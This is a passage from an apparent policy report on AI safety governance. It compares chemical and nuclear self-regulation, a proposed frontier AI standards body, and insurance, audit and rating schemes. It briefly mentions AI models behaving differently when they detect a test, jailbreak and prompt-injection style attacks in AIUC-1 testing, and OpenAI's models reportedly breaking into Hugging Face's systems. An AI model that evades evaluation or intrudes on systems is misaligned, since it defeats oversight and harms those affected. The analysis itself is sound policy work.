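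A joint body may also hold off a law. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modeled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), where companies restrain themselves just enough to persuade citizens that a campaign for regulation isn't worth the trouble. Companies have this incentive only while regulation remains a threat. In the paper's data on American toxic releases, companies cut releases more where conservation groups had more members, which fits the model.

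Companies can hide free riding most easily as members of the industry body. Those with poor records gain more from a shared seal of approval than those with good records, so they may join to hide how poor their records are. If the body doesn't check their work, they get a better reputation without the expense of following the rules, and careful members lose their reason to stay.

### Responsible Care

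The main trade association for American chemical manufacturers launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s to repair the industry's reputation. Members had to accept codes of practice on matters such as pollution, plant safety and transport. But they reported on their own progress, and until 2002 the program did not require outside certification or penalize poor performance.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the program worked, using data from 1987 to 1996 in the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which American factories report how much of each listed chemical they release. King and Lenox weighted the chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of one can do far more damage than a pound of another. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally release each year, and measured how far each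 plant was above or below that amount. A plant with a weighted total of 120, where similar plants averaged 100, would count as dirtier than expected even if its total had been 150 the year before.

This matters because the whole industry was getting cleaner. Suppose members cut their releases by 30% while similar companies outside the program cut theirs by 35%. The program could truthfully advertise the 30% cut, but none of it could be credited to the program.

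King and Lenox combined each company's plants into a single score and compared members with non-members over time. Members did not improve faster, and some estimates suggest they improved more slowly. Dirtier companies were also more likely to belong. The paper concludes that effective self-regulation is "difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions".

The comparison has weaknesses. Companies chose whether to join, and some might have joined because they expected trouble with their emissions. Factories also estimate their own releases, so a member that began measuring more carefully could look dirtier. And if non-members copied the members' methods, the program could have helped both groups without creating a gap between them. Lenox credited most of the industry's progress to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution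 problems* (2002).

By then the association had changed the program. Its representative told the Duke Chronicle that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, and that members now had to complete a security program with outside verification. The critics' complaint about the earlier version still stands, because it concerned the lack of checks. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994), an Australian study of Responsible Care, had already identified the free-rider problem and recommended giving government and the public a role alongside the industry.

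### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 frightened the nuclear industry more than Bhopal later frightened chemical companies, because another accident could have closed every reactor in the country. Within the year, the companies that ran the plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined.

About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other plants. The team spends about two weeks watching operators at work, interviewing them and examining equipment. A nuclear consultant quoted in E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* describes a highly structured process that goes "well beyond what the NRC does", referring to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator. Unlike a government inspector with a checklist,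 a visiting shift manager knows which shortcuts a tired crew is likely to take.

INPO keeps each plant's grade from the public but shares it with the industry's other chief executives, whose opinion matters most to the plant's boss. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard history of the institute, describes annual meetings at which chief executives learned how their plants ranked against everyone else's. An executive with a bad grade had to face peers who knew that an accident at his plant could ruin them all.

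Reactor owners faced financial pressure as well as embarrassment. Federal law requires every owner to contribute if the cost of an accident anywhere in the country exceeds the responsible plant's insurance. The industry commentator Jack Devanney argues that this made the plants insure one another, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get coverage.

Rees also shows that peer pressure had limits. INPO spent years criticizing the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without getting its owner to fix the problems. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company's directors a scathing letter about its management, and the two top executives soon left. INPO knew more about the plant than the NRC did, but it needed the NRC's power to close reactors to make the company listen.

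A typical American reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns in 1980, and by the 2000s most reactors went a whole year without one. INPO's Jeff Place gives the plants' own staff most of the credit for the improvement in ANS's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), and the NRC had also tightened its rules after 1979. Because every operator joined INPO, nobody can compare members with non-members the way King and Lenox did for chemicals. The statistical evidence for INPO's reputation is therefore weaker than the evidence for Responsible Care's, although detailed histories of individual plants make INPO's reputation plausible.

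INPO has also missed serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. The corrosion had been growing for years, and both INPO and the NRC had missed it on their visits.

INPO benefited from two conditions that AI developers lack. First, most electricity companies had local monopolies in 1979, so they could share safety improvements with distant plants without losing customers. Second, the industry had a strong regulator, though it may now be losing that too. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The importance of an independent nuclear safety regulator* (2026) describes a February 2026 roundtable that warned that developments over the previous year had challenged the NRC's independence.

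### Safety rules that shut out rivals

Another danger is that members of a body with real power over its industry can use its rules against competitors. Two such cases, both involving respected safety codes, reached the US Supreme Court.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes the US boiler code. In the early 1970s the code required heating boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades when a small company called Hydrolevel won an important customer with a version that included a time delay.

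A vice president of McDonnell & Miller sat on the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman and prepared a letter asking ASME whether a delay was acceptable. ASME's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted a reply implying that a delay was not acceptable. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then showed customers the official-looking reply, and Hydrolevel's business collapsed.

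In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Court ruled 6–3 that ASME was liable under antitrust law even though it had not approved the scheme or profited from it. The majority reasoned that an organization whose statements can destroy a business has to police the volunteers who speak for it.

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the tubes that protect electrical wiring in buildings. Most were steel, and a manufacturer of plastic tubes wanted the National Electrical Code to allow its product. Many state and local governments write that code into law, so approval was very valuable. An expert panel supported the change, and the final decision went to the 1980 annual meeting of the National Fire Protection Association, which any member could attend.

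Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association, travel to the meeting and vote against the plastic tubes, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The recruits had followed the association's voting rules, but the Court held by seven votes to two that following the rules didn't protect the steel companies from an antitrust claim.

The steel companies argued that plastic could give off toxic fumes in a fire, which was a reasonable concern. A real danger and a commercial motive can support the same vote, so outsiders have to look at the evidence for a rule and at who was allowed to decide. A rule that is harsh on a newcomer is not necessarily rigorous. Hydrolevel's customers went back to the older device because of a letter, although no test had shown that the older device was safer.

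Similar disputes could easily arise over open-weight AI models. A standard might require developers to be able to withdraw a model after release if someone discovers a dangerous ability. The rule would have a good safety reason behind it, since nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. But it would also exclude every open-weight developer, and companies that sell only closed models would gain customers.

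### The plan for a Standards Authority

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a new standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would write evaluation protocols and work with federal agencies to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological threats and deception. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the protocol had been shown to work, frontier models would have to pass before deployment in the United States.

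Hassabis wanted the body to update its evaluations perhaps every three months, retire those that had become too easy, and eventually write secret tests without the developers' help. The rules would cover open and closed models from any country, but only those above a certain level of ability. The board would include open-source representatives, and most of the money would come from industry.

His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA writes and enforces rules, licenses brokers, watches the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Its members fund it, and brokerage firms can't avoid its rules by not joining, because membership is compulsory.

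FINRA also answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC can add to FINRA's rules or delete them, and members can appeal penalties to the SEC and then to a federal court (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Public governors can still develop conflicts of interest, a problem that *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) calls "composition drift".

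The White House considered a similar body for AI under the SEC's supervision, but the leading developers were divided. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency that could block a release from its first day. Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against a standards body. A draft executive order then failed to win enough support within the administration.

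In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies had decided to go ahead with an AI safety body without government oversight. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December they had not announced a launch.

Li (2026), a Chinese summary of that report for Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest public account of the Authority's intended work. The Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority would run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already tests some models,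 but some working group members doubted that it had the resources to keep up.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies had not explained how they would enforce any rules. The name suggests authority like FINRA's, but FINRA can bar a firm from the brokerage business, and no law gives the three developers comparable power over another developer.

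Li reports that Meta and many open-weight developers were not expected to face the first round of evaluations, although the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that the Authority would become a barrier to competitors with no say in its rules. The Straits Times reports that the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere competes with those companies, so it has its own interest in the matter, as Hydrolevel did.

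### What the Frontier Model Forum has achieved

The largest developers already have a joint safety organization, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum has helped fund safety research and published technical reports on evaluations. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about security flaws, threats and worrying abilities in their models.

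This work is useful, and sharing a warning about a new attack costs a company much less than delaying a product. But the Forum has not produced a common test. In June 2026, nearly three years after the Forum began, the four Forum members in the Future of Life Institute's comparison of cyber tests were each using a different set.

The Forum doesn't inspect or punish its members, so it resembles the early version of Responsible Care more than INPO. According to Li, one person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organization would help, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new body.

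### How the plan compares with chemicals and nuclear power

| | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Some chemical companies | Every US nuclear operator | Three founders; other members undecided |
| **Checks** | Companies reported on themselves | Visits by experienced staff from other plants | Auditors certified by the Authority; its own testing undecided |
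| **Cost of failing** | No formal penalty | Disgrace among fellow executives; trouble with insurance | Not announced |
| **Government's role** | Enforced pollution law separately | NRC can shut a plant | No supervision of the Authority |
| **Rivalry between members** | Often strong | Weak when INPO began | Intense |

The Authority's plan to certify outside auditors is a clear improvement on self-reporting, but the auditors would still depend on developers for access. Nguyen and colleagues recommend contracts that combine several years of funding with guaranteed access, including to models that a company uses only internally, so that a developer can't quietly withdraw either.

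Enforcement should be easier in an industry with few companies. The chemical industry had hundreds, and the public had never heard of most of them. If one of three famous AI developers dodged an inspection, the other two would probably find out, and they would have a reason to complain. Thomas argues that competition can help here, because each company wants its rivals scrutinized and any given rule will cost some members less to follow than others.

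But competition makes INPO's method of inspection much harder to copy. A Google engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn things that OpenAI badly wants to keep from Google. The Authority could hire its own staff instead, but Thomas estimates that good AI engineers earn about $1 million a year. A staff of 100 would cost roughly $100 million a year, or $33 million per founder if the three split it equally. A founder that disliked a finding could then threaten to withdraw a third of the budget.

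Thomas would fund the body through a charge on companies that sell computing power, which Congress would impose by law. This would weaken any one developer's hold over the body. Nguyen and colleagues would let industry pay for shared testing tools but not for the work of defining "safe". Both arrangements are better than relying on three donors, but both would probably need help from outside the industry.

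A law could also settle the antitrust problem. If three competitors agree not to release a model until it passes a test, a rival or customer could challenge them in court for agreeing to keep a product off the market. Thomas proposes an exemption for coordination on safety. An exemption for every agreement labeled as safety coordination would have protected McDonnell & Miller, so it would have to require open procedures and a way for excluded companies to appeal.

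The biggest difference between the Authority and INPO is that the Authority has no regulator behind it. The NRC could close a nuclear plant for the same kinds of faults that INPO had warned about. The federal government showed in June 2026 that it can also stop an AI release, when it used export controls to force Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5. It lifted the controls after informal negotiations. But an AI developer, unlike a nuclear operator, has no assurance that following the Authority's rules would prevent government intervention, or that breaking them would prompt it. Even the White House accord on hiring auditors is voluntary, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

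Without a regulator, the Authority's strongest penalty would be to expel a member and say why. Expulsion would hurt a developer only if somebody it depended on, such as a large customer or an insurer, refused to deal with non-members.

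## Insurers and large customers as enforcers

An industry body's rules lack force, but an insurer could enforce them by refusing to cover anyone who breaks them. The insurer would also have reason to care whether the rules work, because it pays when a certified company has an accident. A large customer can refuse to buy, but it may care more about having a report on file than about how the auditor produced it.

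### How claims can reward a better test

Suppose an insurer covers 2,000 companies that use AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Half of the companies have a 1% chance each year of a $1 million accident, and the other half have a 4% chance. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge every company at least $25,000 to cover the expected claims.

A rival insurer with a good test that costs $3,000 per company could offer safer companies a policy for $15,000 and still make money. The first insurer would be left with the riskier companies, whose claims average $40,000, and would soon have to test too.

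Insurers collect data on losses and look for what the companies with the most accidents have in common. They then charge those companies more, inspect the safer ones to check that they are still safe, and refuse to cover anyone whose risk is too high to insure at any price they could charge.

Insurers also learn from claims whether the test works. An insurer would expect about 10 accidents a year among 1,000 companies that passed a good test, but 25 if the test were worthless and the companies were an even mix of safe and risky. It would probably notice the difference within a year or two. But if accidents were a thousand times rarer, it would probably see none in ten years, whether or not the test worked.

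Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the think tank CSIS, credits insurers with much of the everyday safety discipline in shipping, aviation and workplaces. Allen argues that building owners follow fire codes mainly because they couldn't otherwise buy fire insurance. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private checkers of AI systems, paid for the research. Fire and boiler insurance are the best-known cases, and the law helped in both.

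### Fire insurers and Underwriters Laboratories

Electric lighting spread through American cities in the 1880s and 1890s, and bad wiring set buildings on fire. Fire insurers paid for much of the damage, but few knew anything about electricity. In 1893 William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer from Boston, went to Chicago to inspect the wiring at the World's Fair. He persuaded insurers to pay for a permanent laboratory, which opened the next year with about $350 worth of equipment and became Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1901.

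UL's engineers tested products by overloading wires and setting fire to doors, and published lists of the products that passed. An insurance agent who couldn't judge a fuse could check whether it was listed. Manufacturers wanted their products on the list because a customer with unlisted equipment might pay more for insurance or fail to get it.

A manufacturer could still pass the test with a good sample and then sell something worse. In the 1900s UL began sending inspectors to factories to check products from the production line, and manufacturers paid for the labels that showed their goods were under inspection. Manufacturers' fees eventually replaced the insurers' subsidies, so UL came to depend on the companies it tested, as credit rating agencies did later.

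UL had stronger reasons than the rating agencies to stay strict. It kept close ties to fire insurers for decades and had few serious rivals for manufacturers to turn to. Electrical fires were also common enough that insurers could tell from their claims when UL had approved a bad product.

Local inspectors who enforced the National Electrical Code, first published in 1897, often insisted on listed equipment, so it is hard to say how much of UL's success was due to insurers alone. But insurers did create and pay for a credible laboratory before any law required them to.

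Their engineers had an easier job than AI evaluators do. A wire that overheats on a test bench will also overheat inside a wall, but an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test.

### Boiler inspectors and the boiler code

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in Connecticut in 1866. A year earlier, boilers on the steamboat *Sultana* had exploded on the Mississippi River and killed more than a thousand people. Hartford's inspectors climbed into boilers to look for cracks and corrosion, and tested the safety valves. They told owners what to repair, and an owner who refused could lose the policy.

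Hartford typically spent more on inspections than on claims, which made sense if the inspections prevented explosions. If a $20 inspection cut the yearly chance of a $10,000 explosion from 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,000, the insurer would save $40 in expected claims, twice what it spent.

Even with private inspection, American boilers were still exploding hundreds of times a year forty years after Hartford opened. Many owners bought no insurance, so they faced no threat of cancellation. Owners also bore only part of the harm. Before states passed workers' compensation laws in the 1910s, employers could often avoid paying workers who were hurt on the job.

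In March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts passed a law on boiler construction and inspection in 1907, and Ohio adopted its own rules in 1911. Manufacturers might now have to build a different boiler for every state. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) formed a committee in 1911 and published its first boiler code a few years later. States began to adopt it, and explosions became much rarer, although better steel and the spread of electric motors probably helped too.

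The insurers had trained inspectors, kept records of what made boilers fail, and lent engineers to the work on the code. But in four decades they hadn't produced a common code or reached owners who didn't want insurance. The law did both, using the insurers' staff. In many states, an insurance company's inspector can still carry out the legally required inspection.

### Cyber insurance without much inspection

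Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and other computer failures, is a closer comparison to AI than boiler insurance is, and its record is worse. In *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* (2020), Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore described insurers that relied heavily on customers' own answers about their security and risked losing business if they demanded much more. Insurers had more influence after an attack, when they sent in lawyers and technical experts.

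Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 study that Allen discusses. They found that insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, seldom enforced their security requirements consistently, and arguably financed criminals by reimbursing customers for ransoms.

Heavy losses did make insurers stricter for a while. After ransomware attacks surged around 2020, many refused to cover companies that didn't use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. But the effectiveness of such a requirement depends on how well insurers check compliance. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued an Illinois electronics company that had said it used this protection. Travelers alleged that it learned otherwise only after a ransomware attack, and the company agreed to cancel the policy.

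Allen writes that insurers' questionnaires became the de facto checklist for corporate computer security, but also accepts that insurers never agreed on standards an auditor could check. These claims are compatible because practice can converge without much rigor when thousands of companies answer much the same questions and nobody verifies the answers.

Computer security is also harder to inspect than a boiler because hackers, unlike corrosion, look for the server that the inspector forgot to check. AI evaluators have the same problem with people who try to misuse a model.

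### SOC 2, the report that customers ask for

Large customers have had more success than insurers in getting software companies to obtain SOC 2 reports. To produce one, an accounting firm checks a company's security controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over several months.

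According to Inc., complying with a standard like SOC 2 can decide whether a company wins a contract with a large business or a government. Chio (2026), whose company sells tools for checking suppliers, calls a SOC 2 report software buyers' "de facto signal of trust". No general law requires one, but customers asked for it, suppliers paid for it to win sales, and more customers came to expect it, as theories of network effects predict.

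SOC 2 does not guarantee rigor. As with most certificates, the company being examined chooses and pays the auditor. It also describes the system to be covered and designs many of the controls. Like ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 sets no minimum score on an attack test, so a company with a clean report could still have a serious flaw in its software. If an attacker exploited the flaw, customers would have trouble telling whether the auditor had been careless or the report had never covered that part of the system.

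Customers may also be unable to tell whether an auditor did the work. The American startup Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. In March 2026, the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026) accused it in *Delve* of faking evidence for these audits. The writer also alleged that Delve drafted auditors' conclusions for audit firms that approved them without real checks, and that it skipped major requirements while telling clients they had met them all.

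Delve denies this. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says the company is an automation platform that neither conducts audits nor issues SOC 2 reports. In a later statement, Delve described the posts as a mix of fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context. MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), reported that Delve's founders, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign". It also reported that the startup investor Y Combinator had removed Delve from its program, which Kocalar described as "parting ways".

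The accusations came from an anonymous source, and Chio was still calling them allegations in May. Whoever is right, the dispute shows that a buyer can learn little from a finished report. Delve had said in January that it had over 1,000 customers, and it promised to do work in days that usually takes weeks or months. A supplier that needs a report to close a sale has reason to pay for speed, whether or not it leaves time for a proper audit.

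IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that companies that accepted a flawed report could also face legal trouble. That gives buyers some reason to look harder at their suppliers' auditors. An insurer that had promised to pay for any breach at a company with a clean report would have a stronger reason.

### AIUC-1 and the insurance behind it

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco startup, is trying to build that link for AI agents. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in funding, a standard called AIUC-1, and a plan to sell insurance to companies that meet it. Fortune (2025) quotes co-founder Rune Kvist as saying "insurance & standards go hand-in-hand".

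arc42's *AIUC-1* lists the standard's six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and effects on society. A company has to protect the data its agent handles, for example, keep logs of what the agent does, and arrange human oversight. An outside auditor checks its policies and safeguards. The company must also put the agent through thousands of simulated attacks every quarter, according to LRQA, a certification business that sells AIUC-1 assessments. Some of these attacks try to talk the agent out of its rules, and others hide malicious instructions in the material it reads.

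Quarterly tests improve on a certificate that relies on paperwork, because an agent can change whenever its developer updates the underlying model. LRQA names UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs among the early adopters. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, announced in February 2026 that certification had allowed it to insure its voice agents. It says agents its customers build on its platform may already meet up to 75% of the requirements. A buyer would still need to know which agent the auditors examined, and with which tools and data, because an otherwise safe voice agent could be connected to a badly protected customer database.

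AIUC both wrote the standard and sells the insurance, and an easier test would bring it more customers. As arc42 notes, the standard is the initiative of a single small company. But a test that let dangerous agents through would also lead to more claims on AIUC's policies. How much this gives AIUC a reason to keep the test strict depends on how much of each claim it pays itself rather than passing on to other insurers.

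On October 19, 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification that they call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The partnership could help the standard spread quickly, since many software companies already hire accountants for SOC 2 reports and their customers know the AICPA's name. The certification could also repeat SOC 2's weaknesses if buyers again accept the certificate without reading what the auditors tested.

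Even a strict version of AIUC-1 would leave out much of what frontier evaluators look for, because a company that insures an AI customer service agent worries about leaked data and insulted callers, not about whether the underlying model could help someone design a virus.

### Insurers' retreat from AI

AIUC offers insurance in return for testing, but many larger insurers are excluding AI from their ordinary policies. Most ordinary policies were written before generative AI and neither include nor exclude it, so an insurer might have to pay for accidents it never priced. A July 2026 report by AIUC, several insurers and brokers, and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI estimated that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent" in this way.

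In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced a generative AI exclusion for general liability policies, according to the law firm Fenwick. These policies pay when a business injures people or damages their property. Allen counts more than 60 insurance groups that have applied to adopt AI exclusions. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the applicants, and that state regulators approved over 80% of the requests.

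Some of the wording is very broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a shop could lose coverage for a customer's fall on a wet floor if the customer alleged that AI had scheduled the cleaners. But insurers don't always adopt the exclusions they apply for. AIG, for example, obtained the option and said it had no current plans to use it.

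Allen reproduces a chart that compares 14 AI risks with eight common types of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, 13 are covered, 9 have limited coverage and 90 are excluded. These totals overstate the gap, because a business needs only one policy to cover a given risk. Still, some AI risks are excluded from all eight types.

An exclusion does not reward good testing. If an insurer charged $15,000 a year to cover a well-tested agent and $45,000 to cover a badly tested one, a company would save $30,000 a year in premiums by testing well, but it would save nothing if the insurer covered neither.

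Brokers, who earn money by arranging insurance, dislike broad exclusions. John Doyle, the chief executive of Marsh, said they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

New policies are beginning to fill the gap. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, November 10, 2026) describes a product for small and medium-sized businesses whose AI agents cause harm that their cyber and general liability policies don't cover. The insurer CFC added AI coverage to seven of its product lines in June. Munich Re agrees on an error rate with a customer and pays if the AI system exceeds it, so it has to measure the system's performance.

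The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect such a market to grow without much help, as cyber insurance did, and think worries about whether AI can be insured are exaggerated. They may well be right about ordinary business losses. Demand is harder to predict. In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, more than 90% of corporate insurance buyers wanted coverage for AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. But Neil Kessler, who runs the insurance wholesaler CRC Specialty, expects that many businesses won't make room for it in their budgets until there are real losses (Snape, 2026, *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*).

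### Why an insurer may not pay for an audit

Insurers don't always inspect what they cover. Before the 2008 financial crisis, insurers guaranteed complicated mortgage investments that they couldn't properly assess. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that these insurers didn't demand more transparency from the banks, and that their guarantees made the investments more attractive.

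*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026), a September working paper, gives a theoretical reason why an insurer might choose not to audit a firm it covers. In the model, professional firms such as translation agencies use AI and promise to compensate clients when a mistake gets past their staff. An insurer covers part of that compensation and can pay for an audit of how well the staff catch the AI's mistakes.

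In Bauer's illustrative numbers, careful firms miss 16% of the AI's mistakes and careless ones miss 83%. An insurer that doesn't audit sets its price for the average firm, which misses 49%. But in the outcome Bauer studies, only careful firms find it worthwhile to make the promise. The insurer collects premiums based on 49% and pays claims based on 16%, so it expects to pay out about 26 cents for each dollar of premium. With a perfect audit, it would have to charge careful firms a fairer price and would expect to pay out 80 cents.

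The audit would thus reduce the insurer's profit even apart from its cost, so an insurer acting alone buys no audit, however cheap it is. The firm and the insurer together would choose some auditing, and they would choose at least as much if they also counted the benefit to clients. But clients aren't parties to the insurance contract, so the insurer ignores what an audit is worth to them.

Without an inspection, extra coverage doesn't help clients tell careful firms from careless ones, because careless firms can buy large policies too. Bauer recommends a disclosure standard that would let clients see how thoroughly an insurer inspects, so that firms could pay for a stricter inspection and show it to their clients.

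The model leaves out two reasons insurers have paid for inspections. The audit in the model identifies careful firms but doesn't directly prevent accidents, whereas a boiler inspector who found a crack could save the insurer a claim. The model also has only one insurer, so no rival can win over the careful firms with a lower price. The prediction is therefore most plausible where one insurer dominates a small market or where an audit would find few faults that anyone could fix. Both conditions may hold for frontier AI for some time.

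### Losses too large or too rare to insure

The dangers that matter most in frontier evaluations are the hardest to insure, partly because insurers have no useful history of losses. If a kind of catastrophe hasn't happened in ten years, an insurer can be 95% confident only that its yearly chance is below about 26% (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). For a possible loss of $1 billion, the fair premium could be anywhere from almost nothing to about $260 million a year. This calculation assumes the risk stayed the same, which is unlikely when developers release more capable models every few months.

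Even ordinary AI losses vary enormously. Allen's examples run from 812 Canadian dollars for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

Insurers also can't easily inspect the most capable models. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability, which is sensible but leaves insurers to guess how risky it is. Analysts at the broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers have to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

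Insurers also face the risk that many losses happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million a year, and in 19 years out of 20 it will pay between $80 million and $120 million. But if all the companies use the same AI model and a single fault would hit them all, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. The average is still $100 million a year, but an insurer that collected $120 million a year would need more than 80 years of premiums to pay for the fault.

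Many unrelated businesses rely on the same few models. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that causes "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

The damage can also exceed what anyone can pay. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, and specialist insurers offer businesses that use AI at most about $50 million each. A policy's limit caps what the insurer pays for an accident, and therefore what it gains by preventing one. Suppose a $2 million test would reduce the yearly chance of a $20 billion accident from 2% to 1%.

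| Who bears the loss | Loss in an accident | Expected saving from the test | Worth $2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insurer with a $50 million limit | $50 million | $0.5 million | No |
| An insurer with a $300 million limit | $300 million | $3 million | Yes |
| Ten insurers sharing the $300 million | $30 million each | $0.3 million each | Not to any one of them |
| Everyone affected | $20 billion | $200 million | Yes |

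Several insurers often share a large policy, so the third row is realistic. Even if the ten insurers split the cost, they would reject a $4 million test that would be worth 50 times as much to everyone affected.

Contracts move much of the remaining loss away from frontier developers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to the fees a customer paid over the previous 12 months, and other developers have similar terms. These terms make exceptions for some intellectual property claims. A customer that paid $100,000 in fees and lost $10 million could therefore recover at most 1% of its loss from OpenAI. The customer's insurer would have a reason to inspect how the customer used the model, but couldn't demand changes to the model.

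Large customers can't easily threaten to go elsewhere because only a handful of companies sell frontier models. Allen writes that big businesses routinely accept terms from these companies that they would refuse from other suppliers. Some victims aren't customers, such as Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for community defenses, and by early September OpenAI hadn't agreed.

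Governments have dealt with similar gaps before by taking on part of the risk. American reactor owners contribute to the cost of one another's accidents, and the law leaves any losses beyond that to Congress. AIUC and its co-authors outlined an AI version in their July report. A developer and its insurers would cover roughly the first $500 million, and the industry would share a fund in the low tens of billions. The insurers behind the report would gain from the limit on their losses, but the design could also encourage testing. If five developers shared a $20 billion fund equally, each could owe $4 billion for an accident at a rival. Cutting the yearly chance of that accident by one percentage point would be worth $40 million to each, far more than the insurers in the table stand to gain.

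## Public ratings and products built to pass the test

A public rating can put pressure on a developer without a contract, which an insurer or a large customer would need. Someone outside the industry tests rival products in the same way and publishes the scores, and a company with a bad score may lose sales whether or not it wanted to take part. Crash ratings for cars are the best-known success, but the car industry also provides clear examples of manufacturers designing cars to pass a test they know in advance.

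### Stars for crash tests

Euro NCAP, a crash-testing program whose early backers included government agencies, motoring clubs and consumer groups, published its first results in February 1997. Of seven small cars, the Ford Fiesta did best, with three stars out of four, while the Rover 100 got one, according to The AA's *EURO NCAP CRASH TESTS*. Rover soon withdrew the car because the results had put off so many buyers, as What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* describes. (The design dated from 1980, so the rating probably hastened the end of a car that had little time left.)

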